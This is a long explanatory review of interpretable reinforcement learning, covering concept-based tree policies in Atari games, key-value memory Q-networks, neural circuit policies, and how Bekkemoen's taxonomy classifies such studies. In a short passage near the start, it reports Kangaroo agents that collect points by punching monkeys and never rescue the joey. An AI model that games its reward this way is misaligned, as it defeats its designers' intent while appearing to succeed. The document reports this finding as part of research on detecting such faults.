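In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues followed the path through an unguided agent's tree and found that its choice depended on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and that it largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation of over 99%. The opponent's position is therefore nearly as useful to the agent as the ball's, and it may be more reliable because the ball flickers on the screen.

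To check this, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing as usual. The concept agent fell to the level of random play, and so did the networks trained on images, which had been playing well. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles as important, which seemed sensible for Pong. The tree revealed it by showing which relation between the objects led to the action.

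The researchers fixed the problem simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent, which then learned to play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. To edit an image network's inputs this precisely, someone would first have to find the opponent in every frame.

The tree revealed a different problem in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the unguided agents stayed there to punch them. They were maximising the reward correctly, so a person had to know the purpose of the game to see that anything was wrong. With an extra reward for moving towards the joey, the guided agent completed the level.

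The named relations affected the policy's performance as well as its readability. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them and left only the objects' properties, the decision trees got worse in six games, while the neural-network version got noticeably worse in only one, because a network can calculate distances for itself. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concerns trees that people can edit, in the form of programs.

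### The network above or below

Most of these designs connect the readable component to a network that nobody can read. The plan or automaton directs networks that choose the basic moves. The concepts depend on an object detector, and a reward tree is separate from the policy that learns from it. Even Akrour and colleagues use a neural network to estimate values during training, although their finished policy doesn't need it.

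An error in the opaque part can make a correct chart misleading. If the detector in the ladder example mistook a skull for the key, the automaton would move to state 3, and a reader would think the agent was holding the key. The chart would still match the program's computation exactly, because the program would have switched to the network for going back up. Delfosse and colleagues tested milder errors by hiding 5% of the objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels. The neural-network version of their agent learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. This shows that such agents can tolerate small errors, but it doesn't show whether a reader would notice them.

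Some tasks also lack suitable concepts. Delfosse and colleagues say their method isn't ready for Ms. Pacman partly because a list of objects and distances doesn't describe the walls of a maze. One response is to have a neural network supply what the concepts miss. They cite work by Shindo and colleagues that learns a mixture of symbolic and neural policies, and a design by Zabounidis and colleagues with an optional channel that passes additional, unnamed information directly to the part that chooses the action. An agent with such a channel can work with an incomplete set of concepts, but a reader who sees only the concepts can't tell how much they contributed to the decision. Removing the channel doesn't fully solve this, because a learned concept can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call concept leakage.

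## Agents designed to be inspected

The designer of a reward decomposition picks the reward types, and the designer of a concept bottleneck picks the concepts, so both have to guess what people will want to know. With inspection, the analyst decides what to ask about the agent. Bekkemoen considers inspection useful for people who need to understand an agent's inner workings in detail and have enough time to study them.

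The main argument for inspection is that agents can have faults nobody thought of. For example, a table of expected outcomes would be the same for the gridworld agent that learned to go to the treasure and the one that learned to go right, because both reach the treasure four times in five. An analyst who examines what each network has stored might notice that the treasure's position makes no difference to the second agent, and could then move the treasure to check. One of the three studies Bekkemoen places in this category found a very similar fault.

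### A memory of keys with fixed values

In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) wanted to understand what an Atari agent had learned across all inputs, not just one decision at a time. They kept the first part of a deep Q-network, whose convolutional layers turn the last four frames into a list of 256 numbers called an embedding. They replaced the next layer, which ordinarily mixes these numbers to produce the Q-values, with a memory.

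For each action, the memory holds 20 keys, each a list of 256 numbers. Every key has a value, a number that stands for a possible return. The program draws the 20 values at random between −25 and 25 before training and uses the same ones for every action. Training adjusts only the keys and the layers that produce the embedding, so a key for "right" with a value of 25 comes to stand for the situations in which the agent expects a return of 25 from going right.

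To estimate a Q-value, the network compares the embedding h with each of the action's keys k, using the same multiplication and softmax as in an attention module, and then averages the values v:

w_i = exp(h · k_i) / Σ exp(h · k_j)

Q(s, a) = Σ w_i v_i

Suppose the gridworld agent is at its starting square and has three keys for "right", with convenient values.

| Value of the key | Score (h · k) | Weight | Weight × value |
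|---|---|---|---|
| 6.56 (treasure, discounted) | 5 | 0.798 | +5.23 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.005 | +0.01 |
| −8.1 (monster, discounted) | 3.6 | 0.197 | −1.59 |
| Q-value | | | 3.65 |

An ordinary network would output only the total, but here an analyst can also see that the agent predicts either a large gain or a large loss, in proportions close to the true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

The weights resemble probabilities because Annasamy and Sycara train them to. Their training objective has four parts:

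- The Bellman error is the usual squared difference between the Q-value and its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
- The distributional error compares the weights with the spread of returns implied by the reward and by the weights in the next state.
- The reconstruction error measures how well a second network, the decoder, can redraw the frame from the embedding.
- The diversity error is high when different states rely on the same few keys, or when one state spreads its weight over many.

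The distributional and diversity errors conflict slightly. In the gridworld, putting all the weight on one key would minimize the diversity error, but the accurate answer needs two keys. Annasamy and Sycara gave the diversity error a hundredth of the influence of the distributional error.

### From pictures to a hypothesis

The decoder learns to turn embeddings into frames, but it accepts any list of 256 numbers. An analyst can therefore give it a key and get a picture of the kind of situation the key stands for. This picture doesn't depend on what is currently on the screen.

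In Ms. Pacman, the keys with a value of 25 produced yellow blobs in different places for each action. Annasamy and Sycara guessed that the blobs were Pacman and that the agent had memorised positions and the move to make in each. In Space Invaders, the pictures seemed to show particular arrangements of the player's ship and the aliens that occurred during training.

They then measured how well the pictures accounted for the agent's choices. A program compared each frame directly with the pictures, used the similarities as weights in place of the network's own, and chose an action. In Ms. Pacman, its choice matched the agent's about 31% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guesses among the nine actions. The pictures evidently contain some information about the policy but leave out most of it, possibly because the decoder never received a key during training, so its pictures of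 keys are extrapolations.

A score of 80% or 90% would have suggested memorisation, according to Annasamy and Sycara, but 31% was inconclusive. So they built situations that the agent had not encountered in training.

In Ms. Pacman, researchers added a pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it and repeated its old moves. Its weights initially indicated high confidence, so the embedding probably did not capture the extra pellet at all. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangle of aliens by shooting from the far left. When the triangle was upside down, it still shot from the left and failed to clear them.

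They also overlaid four training frames, which produced an impossible picture with Pacman in several places. The weights strongly favoured all four actions paired with the original frames. Each position of Pacman seemed to trigger its own action, regardless of the rest of the board.

Annasamy and Sycara concluded that the agent had learned shallow features and no general relationship between Pacman and pellets or ghosts. This was not apparent from its score, which averaged 6,132 in Ms. Pacman after 10 million frames, compared with 2,251 for a standard agent with the same amount of training. Some of that lead may come from a better exploration strategy, which used the spread of the weights to find actions worth trying.

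The design supplied the keys, their link to a particular action and return, and the decoder. The analysts had to recognise a yellow blob as Pacman, work out what it implied, and invent a test. The game software didn't let them edit the state, so someone had to play until the right test situation came up. Annasamy and Sycara leave automatic detection of such biases to future research.

Clearer pictures would have made the analysts' work easier, but when Annasamy and Sycara gave the reconstruction error ten times as much weight, the pictures improved and the score in Ms. Pacman fell by nearly half. They also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, and found neat clusters around the keys, although Bekkemoen warns that such plots are hard to use well.

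### Circuits small enough to watch

A network with fewer neurons gives the analyst less to examine. Neural circuit policies have very few neurons, sparsely connected in a pattern inspired by the nervous system of a small worm.

The approach began with *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) and *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018), which borrow the worm's tap-withdrawal circuit, which controls how it reacts to a tap. The researchers kept the wiring and used a search-based reinforcement learning algorithm to find new parameters for other tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and parking. Circuits taken from the worm did significantly better than randomly wired ones.

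Each neuron in these circuits has a membrane potential, a number that rises and falls over time as it would in a living cell. The researchers plotted these potentials while the circuit balanced the pendulum and found two groups of neurons with opposing effects. AVM, AVD, AVA and REV kept the pendulum from falling to the left, while PLM, PVC, AVB and FWD kept it from falling to the right. AVA and AVB passed the circuit's decision on to the motor neurons, as they do in the worm.

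This account is far more complete than anyone could give of a network with thousands of neurons, partly because of the wiring. The worm's own reflex also involves competition between two sub-circuits, so the analysts had a good idea of where to look.

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) scaled the idea up to steering a car. Their controller has 19 neurons, and its inputs are 32 features that a deep network computes from camera images. It has 253 connections, about a quarter of the 969 it would have if every neuron received a connection from each feature and each neuron. But watching the 19 neurons doesn't reveal what the features mean.

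In the study in Bekkemoen's category, *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies* (2022), Tylkin, Wang and colleagues trained neural circuit policies to reach goals and avoid moving obstacles in flight. The tasks included controlling a simulated aircraft in a canyon and a drone in a game of dodgeball. They then transferred a learned policy to a real drone. The policy took up 200 kilobytes of memory and ran in real time on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very small and cheap computer. The thesis *Autonomous Flight Arcade*, by their co-author Wrafter, presents flight environments that people can also play, so human and artificial pilots can be compared on the same task.

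According to Bekkemoen, analysts can plot neuron activity in these circuits and characterise it with decision trees. An analyst records a neuron's activity at many moments, together with quantities that people understand, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A program then fits a small tree that predicts the activity from those quantities. For example, one branch might predict high activity when an obstacle is on the left and less than two metres away, which gives the neuron a provisional meaning. An analyst can read 19 such trees in an afternoon, but reading 10,000 would be impractical.

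Such a tree only describes a neuron, and may not match its behavior exactly, whereas the trees of Delfosse and colleagues choose the agent's actions. If two quantities rise and fall together, as the ball and the opponent's paddle did in Pong, the tree may include the wrong one. The analyst has to choose the quantities, judge whether the tree fits, and ideally change one quantity at a time to see whether the neuron responds.

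A small network can also be confusing, because training may give several jobs to the same neuron when few are available. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) starts from the premise that compact networks are inherently easier to interpret, but also measures how interpretable they are. The study, which also appeared as *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2022), scores how well a policy's neurons separate the factors of a task. One of its measures is based on mutual information, or how much a neuron's activity reveals about a factor. Another is modularity, which is high when each neuron responds to a single factor. Two networks of the same size could score very differently, so the number of neurons is only a rough guide to how much an analyst can learn.

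### Hidden layers laid out as a map

The neurons in a network's hidden layers, which lie between its input and output, normally have no meaningful order, so a plot of their activity looks like random dots. In a 2020 study that Bekkemoen describes, Kuramoto and colleagues gave a robot a network whose hidden layers are easy to visualise. The robot learned to avoid collisions in real time, in several physical environments.

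An established way to give a hidden layer a meaningful order is a topographical map. The neurons sit on a grid, and each stores an example of a sensor reading. When a new reading x arrives, the program finds the neuron with the most similar example and moves its example towards x. It also moves the examples of the surrounding neurons, but less:

w_j ← w_j + α n_j (x − w_j)

Here w_j is the example stored by neuron j, α is the learning rate, and n_j is 1 for the best match and smaller for neurons farther away on the grid.

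For example, suppose a robot measures the distance in metres to the nearest object on its left and right, and α is 0.5. When it reads (0.2, 0.9), the best-matching neuron's example moves from (0.4, 1.0) to (0.3, 0.95). A neighbour with n_j = 0.5 moves its example from (1.0, 1.0) to (0.8, 0.975). After many readings, neighbouring neurons store similar examples, so when the robot approaches a wall, the analyst sees a patch of activity slide across the grid instead of scattered flashes.

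Similar readings can still call for different actions, and a map based on similarity alone would put them side by side. In *Learning-Regulated Context Relevant Topographical Map*, Hartono, Hollensen and Trappenberg therefore try to build meaning into the map as well. The map's order may also help the robot learn. *Internal representation of sensory information for training autonomous robot* used supervised learning to train a robot with this kind of map, and reports that the order was important for learning a good strategy.

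This kind of design gives the analyst a smoothly changing picture of the network's state. The analyst still has to find out what each region represents by placing the robot in known situations and seeing where activity appears. For example, the layout alone doesn't show whether a patch of activity in the top left corner means "wall ahead" or "about to turn".

### Why so few studies qualify

Most researchers who analyse the internals of agents study agents that were not designed to be inspected, and Bekkemoen classes this work as post hoc. The post hoc group includes seven interactive systems for exploring a trained agent. DQNViz, for example, shows how a deep Q-network's values change during training and which actions it takes in an episode, while DRLViz focuses on agents with memory. The group also includes the work of Hilton and colleagues, even though they trained the agent they analysed,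 which played the game CoinRun. The research that found an interpretable attention head in the Generals.io agent would presumably be classed as post hoc too, since that network was designed to win.

Bekkemoen narrows the category further by requiring that explainability motivate a study. This excludes compact networks that engineers chose only because a robot has little memory or computing power, even if they are as easy to inspect as a neural circuit policy.

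The two kinds of inspection are also less distinct than the counts suggest, because analysts can use many of the same techniques on either kind of agent. Annasamy and Sycara drew saliency maps by blurring parts of the frame, which works on any Q-network, and they included a test situation for a standard agent as well as those for their own. They also cite earlier work that trained a decoder to turn an existing network's embeddings back into images. But an ordinary agent has no keys to decode, and Annasamy and Sycara consider it almost impossible to find a representation of "going right is worth 25" in its final layer.

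An analyst can plot any neuron in any network and fit a tree to its activity. Neural circuit policies only make it realistic to do this for every neuron, because they have so few. Whether this justifies building a new agent depends on what the analyst could have learned from the old one, and none of the three studies had people investigate both kinds. The key-value agent also trained about half as fast as a standard one.

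### A recent design from robotics

*Learning Visually Interpretable Oscillator Networks for Soft Continuum Robots from Video* (2025) applies the same principle to a model that predicts how a soft, flexible robot will move. The model resembles the transition function of a Markov decision process. It isn't a reinforcement learning agent because it doesn't choose actions.

The model represents the robot as a set of oscillators, or masses connected by springs. One part of the training objective makes the oscillators' relative positions in the model match those in the video image. The model can therefore be drawn directly on a picture of the robot, with larger markers for heavier masses, thicker lines for stiffer springs, and arrows for forces.

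For a robot with two segments, the learned oscillators formed a chain of five. The physics of flexible rods treats such a robot as an infinite chain of connected oscillators, so the researchers recognised the five as a reasonable simplification. They could also compare the arrows with the robot's visible acceleration, and the directions matched reasonably well. A viewer who didn't know the theory would see the same five dots in a row but could not tell whether a chain was correct.

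## Why one study can fit several categories

The three ways of conveying an explanation overlap much more than Bekkemoen's labels show. Bekkemoen counts only one of the 61 intrinsic studies under two headings. That study, by Rietz and colleagues (2022), describes an agent that both produces explanations and has a readable structure.

### Recounting the labels

Bekkemoen lists every study with its labels in an appendix, so readers can check his totals. The intrinsic list has 61 entries, and the counts for all ten subcategories match it if the study by Rietz and colleagues counts twice. The caption of his diagram of intrinsic methods gives 59, probably because he didn't update it after a last search in July 2023 raised the total for the whole review from 183 studies to 189. Two intrinsic studies, by Feit and colleagues and by Terra and colleagues, may have been added then, because they are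 out of order in the list.

The post hoc list has 108 entries for 112 studies. Of the four missing studies, one, by Iucci and colleagues (2021), is in the intrinsic list with an additional post hoc label. Another has no entry of its own because two papers by Lage and colleagues share one. The other two, by Atrey and colleagues and by Beechey and colleagues, appear in Bekkemoen's discussion of saliency and similar methods but not in his list. With these four included, every post hoc count matches too.

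The grand total is still off by one. The three families add up to 191, and only the study by Iucci and colleagues is in two of them, which leaves 190 studies, not 189. Perhaps Bekkemoen counted the two papers by Lage and colleagues as one.

Eight studies have more than one label. Two are by Rietz and colleagues and by Iucci and colleagues. The other six are post hoc studies from groups led by Zahavy, Pan, Acharya, Huber, Stork and Gajcin.

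| Study | Labels | Ways of conveying the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rietz (2022) | Expected outcome; task decomposition | Generation and representation |
| Iucci (2021) | Expected outcome (intrinsic); agent behaviour (post hoc) | Generation in both families |
| Zahavy (2017) | Feature importance; state abstraction; exploratory analysis | All three |
| Pan (2020) | Feature importance; exploratory analysis | Generation and inspection |
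| Acharya (2020) | Agent behaviour; exploratory analysis | Generation and inspection |
| Huber (2021) | Feature importance; important states | Generation only |
| Stork (2020) | Agent behaviour; important states | Generation only |
| Gajcin (2021) | Important states; expected outcome | Generation only |

Only four of the 172 intrinsic and post hoc studies (about 2%) combine different ways of conveying an explanation. They are by Rietz et al., Zahavy et al., Pan et al. and Acharya et al.

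### Methods built from two others

In reward decomposition, the agent keeps a separate forecast for each type of reward. Bekkemoen reports that Rietz and colleagues thought these forecasts lacked context and a high-level overview, so they combined them with hierarchical reinforcement learning. In that approach, an upper policy chooses subtasks and a lower policy carries them out. They tested the combination on a navigation task with one fixed obstacle.

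Suppose a robot has to get around a wall to reach a charging point on the far side, and it turns left, away from the charging point. Turning left is worth 4 more than driving straight on for avoiding a collision, but 1 less for progress. These figures explain why the robot turns, but they don't show that it is heading for the gap at the left end of the wall. The combination also lets a person read the subtask chosen by the upper policy, "reach the left end of the wall", which explains the loss of progress.

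The figures are a generated explanation and the list of subtasks is a readable part of the agent, so the study needs both labels. Saulières also lists it twice, under hierarchical policies and under expected rewards, because the study explains both the policy and single actions.

Iucci and colleagues combined reward decomposition with an earlier post hoc method by Hayes and Shah and tried the combination on a robot in a simulated warehouse. In Hayes and Shah's method, a person asks a question such as "When do you slow down?", and the program matches it to a template, finds the states in which the agent slows down and describes them in words. Only reward decomposition requires a change to the agent before training, so the study belongs to both the intrinsic and post hoc families. Bekkemoen writes that people trust the agent more when they have both explanations, although he lists no user study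 for this paper.

He doesn't treat all combinations this way. Feit and colleagues joined reward decomposition to a post hoc method that searches an agent's recorded behaviour for situations worth showing to a person. Terra and colleagues linked each type of reward to the input features that mattered for it. Anderson and colleagues studied reward decomposition together with saliency maps and found that the two complement each other. He gives all three studies only the label "expected outcome". Five of the ten studies with that label combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation, but only two of those five have a second label. The study by Feit and colleagues fits both families as well as the one by Iucci and colleagues does.

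### Three techniques in one entry

Zahavy and colleagues' study of deep Q-networks that had learned to play Atari games is the only one labelled with all three of generation, representation and inspection. Saulières describes the techniques behind these labels.

- For inspection, the researchers recorded the network's internal activity in many game states and used t-SNE to plot similar activity close together. They also recorded features that people understand, such as the player's position, which helped them to work out what the clusters on the plot had in common.
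- For generation, they produced saliency maps from the network's gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the output.
- For representation, they turned the clusters into a chart, with arrows for the probability of moving from one cluster to another. In the chart for Breakout, each cluster is a picture of the game with the possible positions of the ball in red.

The chart is a representation that comes from inspection, because its boxes are the clusters on the plot. Bekkemoen notes that making the chart required human intervention, and that Topin and Veloso later developed a method to build such charts automatically.

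The triple label also depends on what counts as a study. Bekkemoen's entry is for a 2017 paper, but he notes that it is based on three earlier ones. Saulières lists two of these separately. He puts the paper by Zahavy and colleagues under both plots and saliency maps, and credits the chart to the paper by Ben-Zrihem and colleagues. In his list, neither paper covers all three techniques. One long paper will tend to receive more labels than each of several shorter papers covering the same work.

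The other two studies fit both generation and inspection for simpler reasons. Pan and colleagues explain single decisions by perturbing the input, and they also search for the inputs most likely to lead to an action of interest. Acharya and colleagues reduce an agent's recorded behaviour to a model of its strategies, including each strategy's conditions and consequences. The model serves as an explanation, and building it is also a way of exploring the data.

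### Overlap without a second label

Many other studies have only one label but would also fit another category. Bekkemoen writes that the agent with a key-value memory, which he puts under inspection, can also provide saliency maps. He puts DeepSynth under representation because of its chart of subtasks, but also says that a person can inspect the chart to gain insights.

Some agents can generate an explanation only because part of them is already readable. Goel and colleagues (2018) built an agent for Atari games that learns to pick out moving objects. It first learns from random play, without human labels, to predict how the objects and the camera move and to draw a mask over each object. It then uses and refines this knowledge as it learns to play. The masks describe the state in a form people can see, and displaying them gives a map of the objects and their motion. Bekkemoen classifies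 the study under feature importance, which falls under generation. Saulières places it among methods that make the environment readable, because the agent has learned how the objects move. Both classifications are reasonable, since the masks people see are also the agent's own description of the game.

An agent by Dai and colleagues (2022) has a similar structure. A module compresses the screen into a few concepts, and the program then perturbs each concept to measure its effect on the action. This gives each concept an importance score, which again counts as feature importance. But a person can understand the score only if they can also understand the concept.

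Reward decomposition also depends on readable parts. A reader can understand "Treasure +5.25" only because the designer divided the reward into named types. Bekkemoen includes readable reward functions among the forms of representation but doesn't give that label to any of the reward decomposition studies. Saulières recognises the connection in one case, listing a method by Saldiran and colleagues under both readable reward functions and expected rewards.

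Sometimes representation and generation differ only in whether anyone has connected a display. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* (Kearney, Günther and Pilarski, 2022) discusses agents that learn many forecasts of their own future signals. Each forecast works like a Q-value but adds up some other signal instead of the reward. Its three settings are the signal, the behaviour the agent is assumed to follow, and a discount that determines how far ahead the forecast extends. A person can read these settings to learn what is being forecast, such as whether the agent will bump into something if it keeps moving forward.

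Kearney and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person controlled a robotic third arm that forecast the torque in its own motors, a sign of a coming collision. The researchers turned this forecast into a vibration on the person's own arm. Connecting the vibration did not change the forecast's value, but it made the forecast a message to the person. Kearney and colleagues also note that the settings show what a forecast is about, but if the agent computes it from complicated features, nobody can tell why it has a particular value.

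### Three questions instead of three boxes

One explanation for this overlap is that the three terms describe different things. Generation concerns whether the agent produces a separate explanatory object. Representation concerns whether a person can read some part of the agent or its task. Inspection concerns how much analysis is left for the person. An agent can then have any combination of the three.

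If this is right, it should be possible to find agents with quite different combinations, and the studies in the review do provide them.

| Agent | Separate object | Readable part | Analysis left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model with a separate text network | A sentence | None | Very little |
| DeepSynth | None | A chart of subtasks | Some, to find the unnecessary routes |
| Goel and colleagues' Atari agent | A map of moving objects | The object masks | Some, to work out why an object matters |
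| Agent with a key-value memory | Pictures of the keys; saliency maps | The fixed value of each key | A lot |
| Neural circuit policy | None | None, until someone interprets the neurons | A lot |

The agent with the key-value memory is the hardest to put in a single category because it has elements of all of them. "Inspection" still seems the best single label, since the pictures explained little until Annasamy and Sycara had analysed them.

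But that account isn't completely right, because Bekkemoen defines representation partly by the absence of a separate explanatory object, so a single explanation can't be both generated and a representation. For example, a chart of subtasks and a sentence about that chart are two separate explanations. An agent can provide both, and a study of that agent can fit both categories because Bekkemoen labels whole studies rather than individual explanations.

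Inspection can overlap with another category even within a single explanation. For example, a program generates a t-SNE plot, but a person can learn very little from it without further analysis. Bekkemoen's definition does not rule out this overlap.

The three terms can also be understood as a scale of how much effort it takes to understand an explanation. A finished sentence takes the least, a readable chart takes more, and a network that a person has to analyse takes the most. Bekkemoen partly supports this reading when he says that people can follow an agent's textual explanations without understanding its inner workings.

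This scale doesn't hold in every case, though. A list of three regions with an action for each takes less effort to understand than a hazy saliency map, although the list is a representation and the map is generated. Bekkemoen warns that even a reduced list of states can be overwhelming in a complex environment, and that understanding expected outcomes requires more knowledge of the task than understanding which moves the agent will make next. Effort depends on the size of the explanation and on who is reading it, so the same chart could fall anywhere on the scale, and the three terms can't be defined by effort even though they describe typical amounts of it.

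There is also a practical argument for filing each study only by its main contribution: someone looking for a method has one place to look, and the counts roughly match the number of studies. Saulières does this with decision trees and other readable policies. He accepts that they can explain single actions but files them under explanations of the whole policy, because the readable policy is the main result and the explanation of an action follows from it.

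This rule gives sensible results for DeepSynth, whose main product is the chart, and for the agent with the key-value memory, whose designers mainly wanted to examine what it had learned. It works badly when the combination is the contribution, as in the study by Rietz and colleagues. Giving such studies two labels would be a reasonable exception, but then the study by Feit and colleagues should get two as well. The rule also means that the 43 studies counted under generation are those whose main product is a generated explanation, although more than 43 of the agents can generate one.

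### An agent that plays text adventures

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents an agent called HEX-RL, which isn't in Bekkemoen's list. It plays text adventures such as *Zork*, in which the player reads descriptions of a world and types commands. These games can last hundreds of steps, and an object that earns no points early on may be essential later. HEX-RL produces its explanations in four stages, and each would get a different label.

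1. **It builds a graph of facts.** After each move, a language model answers questions about the game's text, such as "What am I carrying?" The answers become facts with three parts, such as "player, has, lamp", and the program adds them to a knowledge graph. It also divides the facts into four smaller graphs: the properties of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other information such as locations. This is representation, because a person can read the agent's record of the world directly.
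2. **It weighs the facts.** An attention mechanism gives a weight to each item in the smaller graphs, and these weights influence the choice of command. The program selects the items with the largest weights and the facts connected to them. This is feature importance, a form of generation, with facts in place of pixels.
3. **It writes a sentence.** Templates turn the selected facts into English, so "player, has, lamp" becomes "I have lamp". In one example, the agent is up a tree beside a nest and takes a jewelled egg, with the explanation "egg is interactable". This is textual justification, another form of generation.
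4. **It looks back over whole games.** After training, the program records hundreds of games and searches them for the steps that made later progress possible. This is a post hoc method that finds important states, so it belongs to a different family from the other three.

The last stage is necessary because attention can't show why an action without a reward was worth taking. In *Zork*, the player has to pick up a lamp long before reaching the dark place where it is useful. The program estimates how often one step occurs in games that contain another. Suppose the agent takes the egg in 40 recorded games and opens it in 25 of them. It takes the egg in every game where it opens it, so the probability of "take egg" given "open egg" is 25/25, or 1. The probability of "open egg" given "take egg" is 25/40, or about 0.63. Opening the egg seems to depend on taking it, so the program can give "open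 egg" as a reason for "take egg".

Two more filters remove coincidences. The first uses a language model trained on transcripts of people's games to check whether a human player would be likely to make the connection. The second keeps steps that involve the same objects or place, or that have a reward or a high estimated value.

HEX-RL would therefore need at least four labels from two families, and even those wouldn't fit perfectly. The closest form of representation in Bekkemoen's scheme is state abstraction, but the graph describes each state in readable facts and doesn't merge similar states. The graph is also only part of the agent's input, because the network that chooses commands also receives an encoding of the game's text.

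HEX-RL's templates need the graph to supply facts for their sentences, but a person could read the graph without the templates. If studies were filed by main contribution, HEX-RL would probably go under textual justification, because Peng and colleagues emphasise explanations in natural language. That category alone would not show how the text depends on the graph.

Peng and colleagues say that their agent, HEX-RL, "spans more than one" category, although they use a different classification. Theirs sorts explanations by whether they come from training or from later analysis, and by whether they cover one decision or the agent's general behaviour. HEX-RL therefore fits more than one category in at least two classifications.

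### The same studies in other classifications

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Bekkemoen's scheme, and the following four show how much depends on the criterion.

Gilpin and colleagues (2018), writing about artificial intelligence in general, say an explainable system can justify its decisions, interact with people and undergo an audit. Bekkemoen follows them in treating interpretability as passive and explainability as active, and Glanois and colleagues make the same distinction.

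Milani and colleagues (2022) classify explanations by whether they concern the features behind a decision, the learning process and the Markov decision process (MDP), or the long-term behaviour of the policy. Vouros (2022) divides the field into four problems: inspecting the model, explaining the policy, explaining the objectives and explaining the outcome. Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and then by how they explain it.

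The table applies these classifications to five studies. Italics mark placements that follow from a category's general description, and the reviewers made the other placements themselves. The Vouros column is the least certain, because "outcome" could mean either the agent's decision or its consequences. Here it means the decision.

| Study | Bekkemoen | Gilpin and colleagues | Milani and colleagues | Vouros | Saulières |
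|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mott and colleagues' attention agent | Generation | *Active* | Directly generated explanation | *Outcome* | Single action, by saliency map |
| Juozapaitis and colleagues' reward decomposition | Generation | *Active* | *Learning process and MDP* | *Objectives* | Single action, by expected reward |
| DeepSynth | Representation | *Passive* | *Policy* | *Policy* | Whole policy, by graph |
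| Annasamy and Sycara's memory agent | Inspection | *Passive, except for its saliency maps* | *Policy; feature importance* | *Model inspection* | Whole policy, by visual analysis |
| Rietz and colleagues' hierarchical agent | Generation and representation | *Both* | *Learning process and MDP; policy* | *Objectives and policy* | Whole policy, by hierarchy; single action, by expected reward |

Bekkemoen's scheme groups the agents of Mott and colleagues and Juozapaitis and colleagues under generation, but Milani and colleagues' criteria separate them because one explanation concerns pixels and the other rewards. Bekkemoen's scheme separates DeepSynth from the memory agent, while Saulières's groups them at the highest level because both studies concern the whole policy. The work of Rietz and colleagues falls into two places in every column, so its double label is not unique to Bekkemoen's categories.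 Any scheme that distinguishes a plan from the value of a single move would probably divide it too.

Bekkemoen criticises the alternative schemes for having categories that are too broad. He points out that Milani and colleagues' group of directly generated explanations includes sentences, built-in attention, and saliency methods that work on any trained agent. Vouros's category for explaining policies contains both short summaries of an agent's behaviour and simple models that imitate it. The criticism is fair because the methods in each group require very different things from the agent and answer different questions. But when a scheme has more categories, more studies will fit several of them.

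*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* has only two categories, transparent algorithms and post hoc explainability. A built-in attention module has no obvious place in either this division or the common two-way taxonomy.

Even Bekkemoen's broadest divisions are open to dispute, as the work of Akrour and colleagues shows. Their robots follow a short list of example states. Bekkemoen files the work under state abstraction, in the intrinsic family. Saulières treats it as a readable policy made of fuzzy rules and groups it with a method by Hein and colleagues that Bekkemoen classes as an interpretable agent. Since a person can read the entire finished policy, Saulières's placement seems more consistent with Bekkemoen's own definition of an interpretable agent.

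Saulières and Bekkemoen agree more closely about agents that divide a task into parts. Bekkemoen places eight studies under task decomposition, and six of them also appear in Saulières's lists of readable policies. Saulières places five of the six under hierarchical policies and the other, DeepSynth, under graphs.

This comparison is only a rough substitute for a proper test, in which two people would independently apply the same categories to the same studies. Bekkemoen reports no such test of his labels; he rechecked only his decisions about which studies to include.

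A test would also have to allow for agreement by chance, because most of the intrinsic studies belong to one category. If two people assigned labels at random, but in the proportions 43, 16 and 3, they would agree on about 55% of the studies:

(43/62)² + (16/62)² + (3/62)² ≈ 0.55

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. If the two people agreed on 80% of the studies, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.56, which is much lower than 0.80. The smallest category, inspection, would also be the most sensitive to reclassification, since moving one study out of it would reduce its count by a third, compared with about 2% for generation.

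## Whether the explanation matches the decision

How faithful a built-in explanation is depends on how the agent conveys it. A generated sentence can misdescribe the agent's choice. This can't happen when the explanation is the readable rule that determined the action. With inspection, an analyst must propose an explanation before anyone can check whether it is faithful.

Researchers also measure faithfulness in different ways. Bekkemoen finds no clear distinction in the literature between "faithfulness" and "fidelity". When a small model imitates an agent, researchers often measure either property by how often the model and the agent give the same output. This is easy and needs no human participants, but it can miss explanations that give the wrong reason for the agent's actions. For example, the rule "head for the treasure" would score 100% even though the gridworld agent has only learned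 to go right.

Researchers use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation seems. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the output of networks that process text, on tasks such as judging film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital records. They expected that if the weights explained the output, they would agree with other measures of importance, and different weights would produce different outputs.

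They first ranked the words in each text by attention, then compared that ranking with one based on gradients and one based on how much the output changed when they removed each word. Kendall's tau, their measure of agreement, is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. For film reviews, tau was about 0.44 for gradients and 0.34 for removal, so the rankings agreed on roughly 72% and 67% of pairs. For one set of newsgroup posts, tau was as low as 0.07 and 0.06.

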